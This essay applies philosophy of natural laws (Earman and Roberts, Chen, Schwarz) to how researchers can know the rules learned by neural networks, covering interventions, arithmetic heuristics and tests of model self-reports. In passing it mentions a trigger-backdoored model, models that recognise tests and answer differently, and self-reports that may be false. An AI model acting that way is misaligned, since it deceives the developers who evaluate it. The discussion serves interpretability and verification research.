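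For Lewis, the laws of nature are the axioms of the best system, which is the set of true axioms that summarises the mosaic with the best balance of simplicity and informativeness. A list of every event would be complete but far too long, while the axiom that everything is identical to itself is short but gives no information about the mosaic. If the axioms include probabilities, the best system also depends on how probable they make the events that actually occur. Newton's second law, F = ma, summarises the motion of every body in a few symbols. The fact that the planets all orbit in the same direction isn't a law, because it would add another axiom and cover only a handful of bodies.

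The account has odd consequences. Suppose a universe contains only one particle, which moves at constant velocity forever. Its laws could apparently be Newton's, or there could be just one law, that everything moves at constant velocity. Earman and Roberts find Michael Tooley's 1977 example more persuasive. His universe has ten kinds of particle, so there are 55 possible kinds of collision between two particles (45 between different kinds and 10 within a kind). Over all of history 54 of these occur, but by chance no X-particle ever meets a Y-particle. It seems there could be a law that X and Y would destroy each other, or that they would bounce apart. A Humean has to deny that these are two separate possibilities, because the same events happen in both.

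### Laws that govern events

On a governing account, either of Tooley's laws is possible, because a law is a fact in addition to the events. David Armstrong argued in a 1983 book that a law is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. If the relation of necessitation holds between being F and being G, everything that is F must be G. Another universe could contain the same events without this relation, and there it would be an accident that every F is G.

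Chen (2024) suggests in *Laws of Physics* that laws are fundamental facts that govern the world by limiting what is physically possible. He and Sheldon Goldstein call their version of this view minimal primitivism. The laws are primitive because nothing more basic makes them laws. The view is minimal because it doesn't restrict their form, so a law might be an equation of motion or a condition on how the universe began.

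Governing accounts fit the common idea that events follow a pattern because of the laws. But if the same events could have occurred under different laws, it is unclear how anyone could discover the laws by observing events.

### A theory and its rival

Earman and Roberts turn this worry into an argument for Humean supervenience, the claim that two possible universes can't have different laws unless they also differ in some detectable fact. This claim is weaker than Lewis's account, which they don't specifically defend.

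They count a fact as detectable if someone could establish it by a reliable observation or measurement that takes a finite amount of space and time. The measurement can rely on instruments and background theory, so the spin of an electron and the order of amino acids in a protein both count. No one has to be in the right place to make the measurement, as long as the laws of nature permit the measurement. They exclude only facts that imply that something is or isn't a law, or what would have happened in other circumstances.

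Now take any theory T that includes a law L, and let X be the rest of the theory. T has a rival, T*:

T: L is a law of nature, and X.

T*: L is true but is not a law of nature, and X.

Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism provide a real example. Two of them, the divergence equations, describe the fields at a single moment. The other two, the curl equations, describe how the fields change. The divergence equation for the magnetic field B is

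∇·B = 0

which means that magnetic field lines never begin or end. One of the curl equations links B to the electric field E:

∇×E = −∂B/∂t

Taking the divergence of both sides of Faraday's law gives ∂(∇·B)/∂t = 0, because the divergence of a curl is always zero. So if ∇·B is zero everywhere at one moment, it stays zero everywhere. The same reasoning works for the electric field, given that charge is conserved.

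A physicist could hold that all four of Maxwell's equations are laws (call this theory M). Or she could hold that only the curl equations are laws, and that the divergence equations merely happened to be true at one moment and so are true at every other moment (M*). The two theories contradict each other. Unlike the hypothesis that an evil demon deceives us, M* is not far-fetched. It doesn't even require a vast coincidence, because the curl equations explain why the divergence equations stay true.

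Earman and Roberts argue from two premises. First, if Humean supervenience is false, no evidence can favour T over T* or T* over T. Second, if no evidence can favour either, and which regularities are laws is an objective matter, then nobody can be justified on empirical grounds in believing T. Since T could be any theory that includes a law, nobody could be justified on empirical grounds in believing that anything is a law. But they think scientists do have good evidence for laws, so they conclude that Humean supervenience is true.

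### Why no evidence could favour either theory

If laws can vary independently of detectable facts, then for every possible universe in which M is true there is another with the same detectable facts in which M* is true. Any observation that fits one theory fits the other. In terms of probability, for any evidence E,

P(M | E) / P(M* | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | M*)] × [P(M) / P(M*)]

M and M* make every observation equally probable, so the first ratio on the right is 1. A physicist who begins by thinking M three times as probable as M* will still think so whatever anyone observes, so her preference comes entirely from her initial probabilities. No method of choosing between the theories could be reliable either, because it would give the same answer in both universes and be wrong in one of them.

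A defender of governing laws might say that M is better because it explains more, and that good explanations are more likely to be true. Earman and Roberts ask why a preference for such explanations should lead to true beliefs about laws. Experience could not have trained people to have the right preference, because any rewards for their theories, such as better mousetraps, more children or Nobel Prizes, are detectable events and would be the same whether M or M* was true.

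This part of the argument is strong against anyone who thinks observation alone can distinguish M from M*. It is weaker against someone who thinks that a preference for simple or explanatory laws is a basic part of rational belief and needs no record of success to justify it. Earman and Roberts reply that something must make even a basic rule a rule for finding the truth, but their opponents need not accept this.

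### Risks that no evidence could expose

The other premise still allows people to be justified in believing things that their evidence doesn't prove, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. Earman and Roberts accept this, because if evidence had to exclude every alternative, no one could learn anything general from experience. They object to taking a risk of error that no one could ever detect. If someone predicts that the sun will rise and it doesn't, others can see that she was wrong. But suppose she already accepts all four of Maxwell's equations as true, and then adds that all four are laws. She could be wrong about the addition without anyone ever being able to detect it.

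They call this a sham risk and say the norms of science don't license it. They say empirical evidence can't justify such beliefs, though they allow that something else might, as perhaps with religious beliefs. They also acknowledge that the principle expresses a value they want science to keep, not a discovery about the world.

General relativity allows pairs of universes that differ in their overall shape even though no observer in either could tell which one she was in. By Earman and Roberts's reasoning, science may be unable to settle such questions about the shape of the universe. Some physicists might not welcome this consequence of the principle, and Earman and Roberts leave open whether it counts against their view.

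### Van Fraassen's refusal

Their principle resembles one that Bas van Fraassen had used for a more sceptical purpose. Van Fraassen held that someone who accepts a scientific theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about everything people can observe, and need not believe that it is true. Alan Musgrave objected that this belief already goes far beyond anyone's evidence, so one might as well believe the whole theory. Van Fraassen replied that the apparent courage of believing the whole theory is "empty strutting and posturing", because that belief can't come into conflict with experience any sooner than the weaker one.

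He also rejects the idea that science discovers laws. He takes the impossibility of choosing between M and M* as a reason to stop asking which equations are laws, not as a reason to adopt a Humean account. Earman and Roberts say that their argument is not addressed to him, because they assume that scientists can have good evidence for laws.

Van Fraassen's position is consistent and the least risky, and nothing in Earman and Roberts's argument refutes it. But it depends on drawing the line between the observable and the unobservable at what normal, unaided human perception can detect. Earman and Roberts see no reason to trust a well-understood instrument less than an eye, and they think the line is vague and moves as science develops. They add that we would have to give up a lot of successful science if discovering laws were not among its goals.

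### Chen on simplicity

Chen (2025), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, wants to keep the idea that scientists discover laws, and argues that Humeans are no better placed than non-Humeans to explain how they do it. On Lewis's account the laws follow from the whole mosaic, but people observe only a small part of it, and not in full detail. Chen's 2023 draft of the paper gives the example of a universe just like ours except for the number of particles in a small region of a distant galaxy that no one ever observes. This difference would violate Einstein's equation for gravity, so the best system would be different and more complicated, but everyone's evidence would be the same.

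Similarly, everything observed so far fits F = ma. It also fits the hypothesis that F = ma holds until midnight tonight and a long formula involving the ninth power of the mass holds afterwards. To reject the second hypothesis, a scientist needs some reason to expect simple laws. Lewis's definition doesn't provide one, because the best summary of a messy universe could be very complicated.

Chen therefore proposes a basic principle that, other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. He does not say that they are more likely to be true, because this would contradict the rules of probability. For example, the claim that the universe either satisfies Einstein's equation or is one of a few arbitrary exceptions is more complicated than the claim that it satisfies the equation. The more complicated claim can't be less likely to be true, because it is true whenever the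 simpler one is, but it can be less likely to be a law.

Chen treats the principle as basic. He argues that scientists need some such assumption to learn from experience, and that this one works better than the vague idea that nature is uniform. Since both Humeans and their opponents need it, he concludes that neither side has an advantage in explaining how people know the laws.

He is right that defining laws as a summary of the mosaic doesn't reveal what the unobserved part of the mosaic is like. But Earman and Roberts were distinguishing assumptions that evidence could show to be false from assumptions that it couldn't, not claiming that Humeans need no assumptions. If someone bets that F = ma will still hold after midnight, observations the next morning could show that they were wrong, but no evidence could ever show that a bet on M against M* was wrong. Chen answers that this difference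 would matter only to someone who had the entire mosaic and still didn't know the laws, and no scientist will ever be in that position. Whether his reply succeeds depends on whether risking an error that no one could ever detect is worse than risking one that people could detect but won't.

Simplicity also does not clearly favour M. M* has two laws and M has four, though M's are more informative. Earman and Roberts think such pairs of theories are about equally complex. Chen's principle is much more convincing as a reason to reject the midnight formula.

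### Schwarz on what governing laws require

Wolfgang Schwarz agrees with Chen that Humeans need a basic principle about simplicity. In *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, a blog post on the 2023 draft, he argues that for a Humean the principle means that the mosaic probably has a simple and informative summary, whereas for someone who believes in primitive laws it means that these laws are probably simple and informative. The second assumption is about something no one observes, and Schwarz argues that further principles are needed to connect it with events.

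The laws have to be true. On Lewis's account this is trivial, because the best system contains only true axioms. But Schwarz asks why a false proposition couldn't be a law if being a law is a primitive feature that some propositions have and others lack. Van Fraassen raised the same problem in 1989. A defender of governing laws may reply that a fact which could attach to a falsehood wouldn't deserve the name "law". *Knowing the Powers* (Schwarz 2021) answers this kind of move with a story about a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has arthritis or fibromyalgia. She decides to call whatever he has "julitis". She can now be certain that he has julitis, but she is no closer to knowing how to treat him.

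Laws that involve probabilities raise a harder problem. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that tails is twice as likely as heads, and that these two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. The coin lands heads, tails, heads, heads. The probability of this sequence is 1/16 if the coin is fair and 2/81 if it is biased, so the probability that it is fair rises from 50% to about 72%. The calculation assumes that if the chance of heads is 1/3, one should be 1/3 confident of heads. But if chance is a primitive quantity in the world, it isn't clear why anyone's confidence should match it. No sequence of tosses is logically inconsistent with any chance between 0 and 1, so observation can't establish this connection between chance and confidence. A believer in primitive chances has to add it as another basic principle.

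Even with these principles, the laws might leave things out. Schwarz imagines a universe whose laws are simple and true but do not mention certain fundamental properties, which behave completely irregularly. If these properties determined the melting points of metals, one piece of gold might melt at 1064 °C and the next at a very different temperature, without violating any law. Scientists rightly consider such possibilities very unlikely. To justify this, a believer in governing laws has to assume that events as a whole are orderly, which is the assumption the Humean began with. By Schwarz's count, the believer in primitive laws needs two or three basic principles in addition to the Humean's one.

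The example of the melting points is the strongest part of Schwarz's reply. A defender of governing laws could insist that informative laws would cover every fundamental property, but this would amount to assuming that the whole mosaic is orderly. Schwarz's claim about truth is easier to resist. Chen assumes that laws are true, and Schwarz allows that truth might be part of the concept of a law if "it is a law that" is a basic expression and does not name an additional thing in the world. He thinks the problem about chance would remain even then. The comparison also depends on his view, based on his own earlier argument, that Humeans can derive the link between chance and confidence from other plausible principles.

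### Experiments on a Humean account

Some philosophers think Humeans have the worse problem. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, point out that physicists learn mostly by creating situations that have never existed. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted placed a compass needle parallel to a wire carrying a current, and the needle turned to lie across the wire. Earlier experimenters had started with the needle across the wire, so they had seen no effect. Physicists set up such experiments because they expect a true law to hold in the new situation. Dewar and Weatherall argue that a Humean has no right to expect this, because the best summary of events in one region need not apply anywhere else, and because different events could have made the laws different.

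A Humean can answer the point about other regions by assuming, as Schwarz allows, that the mosaic as a whole is orderly. If Schwarz is right, Dewar and Weatherall's opponents need that assumption too. The other point is harder to answer. One more experiment is usually too small a part of the mosaic to affect the best system. But in Tooley's universe, a single collision between an X-particle and a Y-particle might change which system is best, and that is the experiment a physicist there would most want to perform.

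## Whether knowledge of laws is a model for knowledge of trained systems

In Tooley's imagined universe, no X-particle ever meets a Y-particle, so nobody there can observe what such a collision would do. But a researcher can set a network's activations to a state that would never otherwise arise, then run the network to see how it responds. Much of the argument about laws assumes that nobody can do experiments like this, so it applies only partly to learned rules.

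Earman and Roberts, Chen, and Schwarz wrote about physics, and they might not accept extending their arguments to networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the study of networks with natural science, but they ask what makes a good explanation of a network, not what makes something a law.

### An empirical science of mathematical objects

A trained network is a mathematical function, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers mostly study it by experiment rather than by proof, the way people learn about numbers. The researchers observe a network, form a conjecture and try to refute it, as a biologist would with a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore describe interpretability as a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal. Unlike physicists, who start with observations and look for mathematics that describes them, interpretability researchers already have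 the mathematics and look for a description of what it does.

Researchers who study trained networks can observe every quantity exactly, repeat their experiments and intervene anywhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. That physicist might still be unable to explain a storm, because listing its atoms would not explain it. To explain a network, researchers have to posit features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken to subatomic particles.

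Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the same gap between access and understanding. In a statistical model that predicts blood pressure from age and salt intake, each coefficient has a meaning, such as the rise in blood pressure for each extra year of age. People can also inspect a neural network's weights, but they generally can't interpret them this way. There are also too many weights to read, since the eight billion in a small Llama model would take about 250 years at one per second.

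Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, worries that this opacity makes it harder to learn from failures. After a plane crash, investigators work back to the cause from the flight recorder and the wreckage, and Schliesser sees no equivalent for language models. But developers have one advantage over crash investigators. If they have kept the weights, the input and the random choices, they can rerun the failure and record every activation, although working out what the recording means is the hard part.

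People don't always need to know a network's rule to learn from it. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three measurements that most affected its accuracy and used them to formulate a conjecture. Only a proof can justify the conjecture, so it doesn't matter how the network made its predictions. A doctor who acts on a network's diagnosis has no separate proof, so the network's rule may matter a great deal to her.

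### T and T* for a network

Earman and Roberts paired each theory with a rival that accepts the same regularities but denies that one of them is a law. A similar pair is possible for a network and a procedure R:

T: The network computes its answers by R.

T*: The network gives the answers R would give, but computes them in some other way.

Let R be the schoolbook method of addition, and let the other way be the idealised version of Haiku's two paths. Both procedures give the correct sum for every pair of numbers. If the evidence E consists only of the network's answers, then

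P(E | T) / P(E | T*) = 1

Earman and Roberts' first premise holds here, because no evidence of this kind can favour either T or T* over the other. By their second premise, nobody could then have empirical grounds for believing that the network uses the schoolbook method, however many sums it got right.

The premise fails if interventions count as evidence. Suppose that while the network computes 36 + 59, a researcher replaces the result of adding the last digits, 6 + 9, with the result for 9 + 9. Under the schoolbook method, the network writes 8 and carries 1, the tens come to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 98. Under the two-path procedure, the last digit becomes 8 but the estimate is still 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, so the answer is 88. (This is a calculation about two idealised procedures, not a result from Haiku.)

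Real interventions don't always produce the predicted answer. Suppose each procedure gives its own predicted answer in 80% of trials and the other's in 10%. A single answer of 88 then multiplies the odds of the two-path hypothesis against its rival by eight, and two independent answers of 88 multiply them by 64. In physics, the corresponding factor for M and M* was always 1.

Earman and Roberts discuss a common complaint about arguments like theirs, which is that they restrict too severely what can count as evidence. They think this is a good objection to some arguments but not to their own, since they accept any reliable measurement that takes a finite amount of space and time. Reading or changing an activation easily meets that standard. The complaint would therefore apply to an argument that learned rules are unknowable because outputs can't distinguish them. Such an argument would ignore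 evidence from activations, much as van Fraassen chose to count only what people can perceive unaided.

There may be a practical reason for such a restriction. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't inspect its weights, so it can't distinguish T from T*. But on Earman and Roberts's account, a fact is detectable if someone could measure it, and the developer could measure this one. If the hospital believes T, it isn't taking what they call a sham risk, because someone with access to the weights could show that the belief was wrong.

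Researchers can even test a close counterpart of M and M*. Suppose two activations, x and y, are equal at every layer on every input. Something in the network may keep them equal, or the first layer may make them equal and the later layers may pass on whatever difference they receive, which happens to be zero. The second possibility is like M*, in which the curl equations preserve a fact that was true at the start. To find out which is happening, a researcher can add 1 to x in an early layer. If the difference disappears later, the network corrects it. If it is still 1 at the last layer, the network probably just passes it on. A physicist can't run this test on magnetic fields, because under both theories nothing that happens in the universe could change whether ∇·B is zero.

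A sceptic could strengthen T* to say that the network has responded to every intervention tried so far as R predicts, but computes something else. The many explanations of the XOR network show that such rivals can exist. But the two hypotheses may predict different results for an untried intervention. If they agreed about every possible intervention, insisting on one would be a sham risk by Earman and Roberts's standard, and researchers could reasonably treat the two as different descriptions of one rule.

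This also makes it less important to choose between Humean and governing accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it, meaning that two networks alike in all these facts must have the same properties. A network's properties do not supervene on its outputs in this way, since two networks can give the same answers by different methods. A learned rule is therefore more than a pattern in the outputs, and it helps to produce them, as a governing law would. But it is nothing beyond the weights and the activations they produce, so relative to these it looks more like a Humean summary. A researcher can accept both claims, whichever account of the laws of nature is correct.

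### Whether training favours simple rules

Researchers can try only some of the possible interventions, so they still have to choose between rules that fit all the results. For physics, Chen advises regarding the simpler candidate as more likely to be a law. Whether similar advice works for networks depends on what training tends to produce.

Some evidence suggests that training favours regular solutions. A network with more weights than training examples could in principle store each example separately. Freeborn recounts that theorists therefore expected very large networks to memorise their data and do badly on new cases. In many experiments, errors on new cases did rise as networks became just large enough to fit all their training data, but fell again as the networks grew further, a pattern called double descent. So something in training seems to favour solutions that generalise over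 others that fit the data equally well, possibly because a compact rule leaves more of the weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it. The small network for modular addition also moved from memorising to a compact rule.

Success on new cases shows that a network has found some regularity, but not that its rule is short. Freeborn himself expects the knowledge in networks to be fractured, meaning spread over many fragments that each work well in a limited area. He starts from the mathematics of a common type of neuron, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Such a neuron is either off or passes its input on unchanged. For all inputs x that leave the same neurons on, the whole network computes a linear function:

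f(x) = A_k x + b_k

A_k and b_k change when a neuron switches on or off, so the network computes a separate linear function in each region k. Freeborn trained a network with 697 weights on a smooth imaginary landscape with a peak and a crater, and the network reproduced it as a surface made of flat pieces.

This is not yet evidence against simple rules. A regular polygon with a thousand sides is also a patchwork, but "circle" is the best short description of it. Freeborn's hypothesis needs evidence that the fragments do not together form something simple.

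*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". It used patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the correct answer appeared in the second half of the network, where about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce it.

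Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics, because the model adds up many narrow rules of thumb and no single procedure seems to organise them.

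They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit its pattern dropped by an average of 29% from an initial 95%, and it generally dropped less on other problems. The effect was limited partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than problems it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Predicting which subtractions the model will get wrong would therefore require adding up many small contributions.

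The models also kept relying on the heuristics as training continued. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero in versions of Pythia from different points in training, including the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a different method had come first.

The two paths that researchers found in Haiku in 2025 resemble the heuristics for ranges and last digits, but they work together in an orderly way. The abstract algorithm proposed for modular addition also combines partial clues. A collection of partial rules can therefore be a single algorithm when described at a higher level. Llama's scattered mistakes suggest that its heuristics don't fully combine into one.

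Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the model's own divisions may differ. They also chose models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might be more likely to learn something like the schoolbook method.

### Simplicity as a weaker guide

On this evidence, training favours rules that generalise, but the rules it produces are often imperfect. Even in physics, Chen treats simplicity as fallible. "A guide is not a guarantee", he writes, and the real laws may be less simple than the ones physicists accept. He also allows other virtues, such as informativeness, to outweigh simplicity. Abrahão and Arroyo (2023), in *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, go further, arguing that simplicity can't be the only intrinsic criterion for people who believe in objective, knowable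 laws. With networks there are additional reasons for caution.

The counterpart of the midnight formula for a network is the hypothesis that the network follows one rule until a trigger appears and then follows another. Researchers have deliberately built such networks, including the version of Gemma that took risks only when its prompt contained a trigger. A developer who dismissed this hypothesis because the rule is more complicated would be ignoring the kind of rule that worries developers most.

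What counts as simple is also less clear for networks than for physical laws. Chen accepts that there is no single measure of simplicity, and mentions the number of adjustable parameters, the length of the axioms and conceptual simplicity. He thinks this does little harm in physics because the measures agree well enough in the important cases, but they may not agree for a network. Most people would find it simpler to subtract 113 from 150 than to add two angles and look for the peak of a cosine, but the small transformer learned to use angles. Researchers who prefer rules that people find simple could therefore miss the rule the network has.

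AI researchers can test a preference for simplicity in a way that physicists can't. For small networks, they can guess the simplest rule that fits the outputs, then inspect the networks and count how often the guesses were right. The principle that the simplest rule is the correct one then becomes an ordinary generalisation about a certain kind of network, with a known error rate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a principle similar to Chen's, which they call explanatory optimism. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless otherwise. They accept that some networks instead memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. Needing an assumption is a reason for a field to work as though it were true, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true of any particular model.

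### What a true rule leaves out

Even an accurate account of a rule may not be enough to predict what a network will do. Schwarz made a similar point about physics, arguing that the melting temperature of gold could vary irregularly without violating any law.

For a network, suppose that a mechanism M implements a learned rule and that everything else in the network is O. Each gives a score to every possible answer c, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total. If the rule's answer is r, the network outputs r only if, for every other answer c,

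M(r) − M(c) > O(c) − O(r)

In words, the mechanism must favour r by more than the rest of the network favours c. Suppose the mechanism for addition gives 95 a lead of 4 over 94. If the rest of the network favours 94 by 3, the output is still 95. If it favours 94 by 5, perhaps because the user has insisted that the answer is 94, the output is 94. The account of how the network adds was correct in both cases. (In real networks, the parts also affect each other, so their contributions don't simply add up.)

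To predict behaviour from one learned rule, developers have to assume that nothing else in the network will override the rule on the inputs they care about. This assumption plays the same role as the orderly mosaic in Schwarz's argument. Developers can test part of it. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations outside their proposed mechanism with average values, and the mechanism alone kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure. But they tested it only on sums presented on their own that the model already got right, so the result doesn't show what happens when a sum appears in the middle of an argument, or why the model gets other sums wrong.

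Knowing a rule can still be useful. A developer who knows how a network adds can predict its answer when nothing interferes, and if the answer is different, she knows to look for interference. To predict the answer without assuming that nothing interferes, she would need to know about the rest of the network, which researchers understand only partly in large models.

### Differences between networks and nature

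A developer with complete access to a network's weights doesn't have to guess at hidden facts from a small sample of events. In physics, Chen considers a law so detailed that it allows only the actual history of the universe, and rejects it in favour of Einstein's equation because the equation is simpler. The nearest equivalent for a network is the full list of its weights, together with the program that runs them. Everyone already knows that this description is correct, so its complexity is no reason to doubt it. Researchers want a shorter description because people can't use the long one, and they can check the shorter one's predictions by running the network.

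Exact repetition lets researchers test statements about what would have happened. To test whether a compass needle would have stayed still without the current, a physicist has to repeat the experiment with the current off and trust that nothing else relevant has changed. A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, changing one activation the second time, and be almost certain that any difference in the output comes from that change. Tiny rounding differences can also change the output, as the tests of expert routing showed.

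People also know how a network came to have its rules. They chose its design and training data but not the rules themselves, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks are grown rather than built. For small networks, training many of the same design can provide the initial probabilities that physicists lack. A physicist who thinks M three times as probable as M* can't check this against a sample of universes. But if 70 out of 100 small networks of the same design use the Clock and 30 use the Pizza, then 70% is a reasonable initial probability that the next one will use the Clock. Developers can't afford to train a large commercial model a hundred times, so they have much less evidence of this kind about the models that matter most.

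A law of nature is supposed to hold everywhere, so physicists can combine measurements from different laboratories and centuries, whereas a learned rule belongs to one network. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in four models, which gives some reason to expect them in a fifth, but the fifth would still have to be tested. Further training can also change the rule. In Pythia, the heuristic neurons that survived to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution in earlier versions, so a description of an early version would have become partly wrong. Between rounds of training, however, a developer is in a better position than a physicist, because the network's rule can't change while the weights and the program stay the same, although it may depend on a date in the prompt.

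Finally, some AI systems, unlike planets, can react to being studied and make claims about themselves. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Ross King (2026) counts it as an advantage of science that "nature is honest". Experiments may be noisy and hard to interpret, but the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone, whereas in business, politics and warfare people or machines may try to mislead each other. King is writing about AI systems that study nature, but his contrast also applies to the study of AI systems. Some models can recognise tests and answer differently in them, so a sample of their behaviour may be misleading in a way that a sample of planetary positions is not, although their weights stay the same while researchers read them. A model can also describe its own rules, which is a kind of evidence physicists don't have, but the description may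 be false.

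## Checking reports and inspection against each other

A developer who doubts a model's account of its own rule can inspect the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did when Haiku claimed to have carried the one in an addition problem. But inspection can also go wrong. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that fit one tiny network, and Heap and colleagues found units with convincing descriptions in networks that had learned nothing. So developers need to check an inspection method before using it to check a report. They can't do this by comparing its results with the network's real rule, because they need the method only when they don't already know that rule.

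### The thermometer problem

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes the same circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer shows the height h of a column of mercury, and its user needs a formula T = f(h) to convert that height to a temperature T. Early makers often assumed that mercury expands evenly, so that a height halfway between the marks for freezing and boiling water means 50 degrees. To test this, they needed another way to measure temperature, but other thermometers relied on similar assumptions about other substances. Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked at the same two points gave different readings in between.

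In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers did much better. This test can rule out bad instruments, but it can't prove that the ones that pass are right, since they might all be wrong in the same way.

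Chang also describes how people improved their measurements without a secure starting point. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Later they used thermometers to correct those feelings, for instance when the same water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. He calls this epistemic iteration. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by trying a method on small networks whose rules they have worked out in detail, then using it on larger ones.

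### Agreement between different instruments

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote that one reason to trust microscopes is that those built on different physical principles can show the same thing. An electron microscope shows small dark spots in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope, which uses light, shows the same arrangement of spots. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false picture.

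His other reason comes from tiny metal grids that help people find their place on a slide. Technicians draw a large grid with a letter in each square and shrink it until it is too small to see. Under the microscope, the grid and its letters are visible again. People can trust what they see because the technicians made the grid that way.

In a trained network, a rule that researchers plant themselves corresponds to the grid, and agreement between a self-report and an inspection method corresponds to the two microscopes. This agreement is strong evidence only if the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose 1% of models have a certain hidden rule, and a self-report and an inspection method each detect it in 60% of those models and give a false alarm for 5% of the others. A positive result from either one raises the probability that a model has the rule from 1% to about 11%. Positive results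 from both raise it to about 59% if their errors are independent, but leave it at about 11% if they always make the same errors.

### Comparing what drives a choice and a report

Atkinson and colleagues developed a way to test self-reports without reading them. If a report is grounded, some of the same parts of the network should produce both the report and the behaviour it describes. They tested this on Qwen3-32B, the model they had trained on the choices of 100 invented characters. They compared a version saved early in training, which already chose well but reported badly, with a late version that did both well.

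The fine-tuning had added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to each layer and left the original weights unchanged. When the researchers removed these adapters layer by layer, they found that the late version's preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early version's did. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words.

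An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 layers, the model's choices were good but its reports were not. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights.

The main test used 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same data, but one was added to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. All 64 models made good choices. The models built on the early version gave inaccurate reports (correlations below 0.3), while those built on the late version gave accurate ones (above 0.9).

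The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. They did this by gradually turning the adapter on and tracking each part's effect on the model's predictions, which is a cheaper approximation of patching. This gives two lists of scores, a for the choices and b for the reports, which they compared by their cosine similarity:

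similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

Because these scores are only estimates, the researchers also intervened by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how well the model did the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

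This is some of the best evidence so far that a report can be based on the rule it describes. If the choices and the reports depend on the same weights, the reports are less likely to come from the separately stored facts that Morris and Plunkett warned about. A more direct test would alter a single preference inside the network and check whether the choices and the report change together.

The test separates groups of models much better than it classifies single ones. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.26 for the accurate reporters and 0.10 for the others. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, and half of all models reported accurately, about 88% of models scoring above 0.21 would be accurate reporters, but so would about a quarter of those scoring below it. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a low score is not strong evidence against a report, and suggest that some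 low-scoring models may be right without being grounded.

The scores might reflect some other difference between the early and late versions of the model, because every accurate reporter was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version. To check this, the researchers looked at the 100 original characters within the early version alone, where some reports were more accurate than others. Similarity and accuracy were still correlated, but only at 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

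The test also covers only these simple preferences. The researchers could validate it only because they could work out each model's preferences from its choices, and they acknowledge that validating any internal measure requires some setting in which the truth is known.

### Training a model to explain computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about a target model, using the results of inspection as the correct answers. The models learned to answer three kinds of question: what a given internal feature responds to, how the output changes when researchers patch an activation, and how the output changes when they remove a hint from a multiple-choice question. For the first kind, the correct answers came from automatic descriptions of features. For the other two, they came from running the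 experiments.

A model usually explained itself better than a different model could. After both were trained to predict the results of patching Qwen3-8B, a copy of Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54% of the time. On questions about hints, Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Before this training, Qwen was right only 5% of the time on patching and 9% on hints.

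A closely related model can share this advantage. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B described its features just as well as a copy of the target did. Qwen did worse, and so did the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in most comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's. Developers can therefore get a second opinion from a related model, but "privileged" is a slightly misleading word for access that another model can have.

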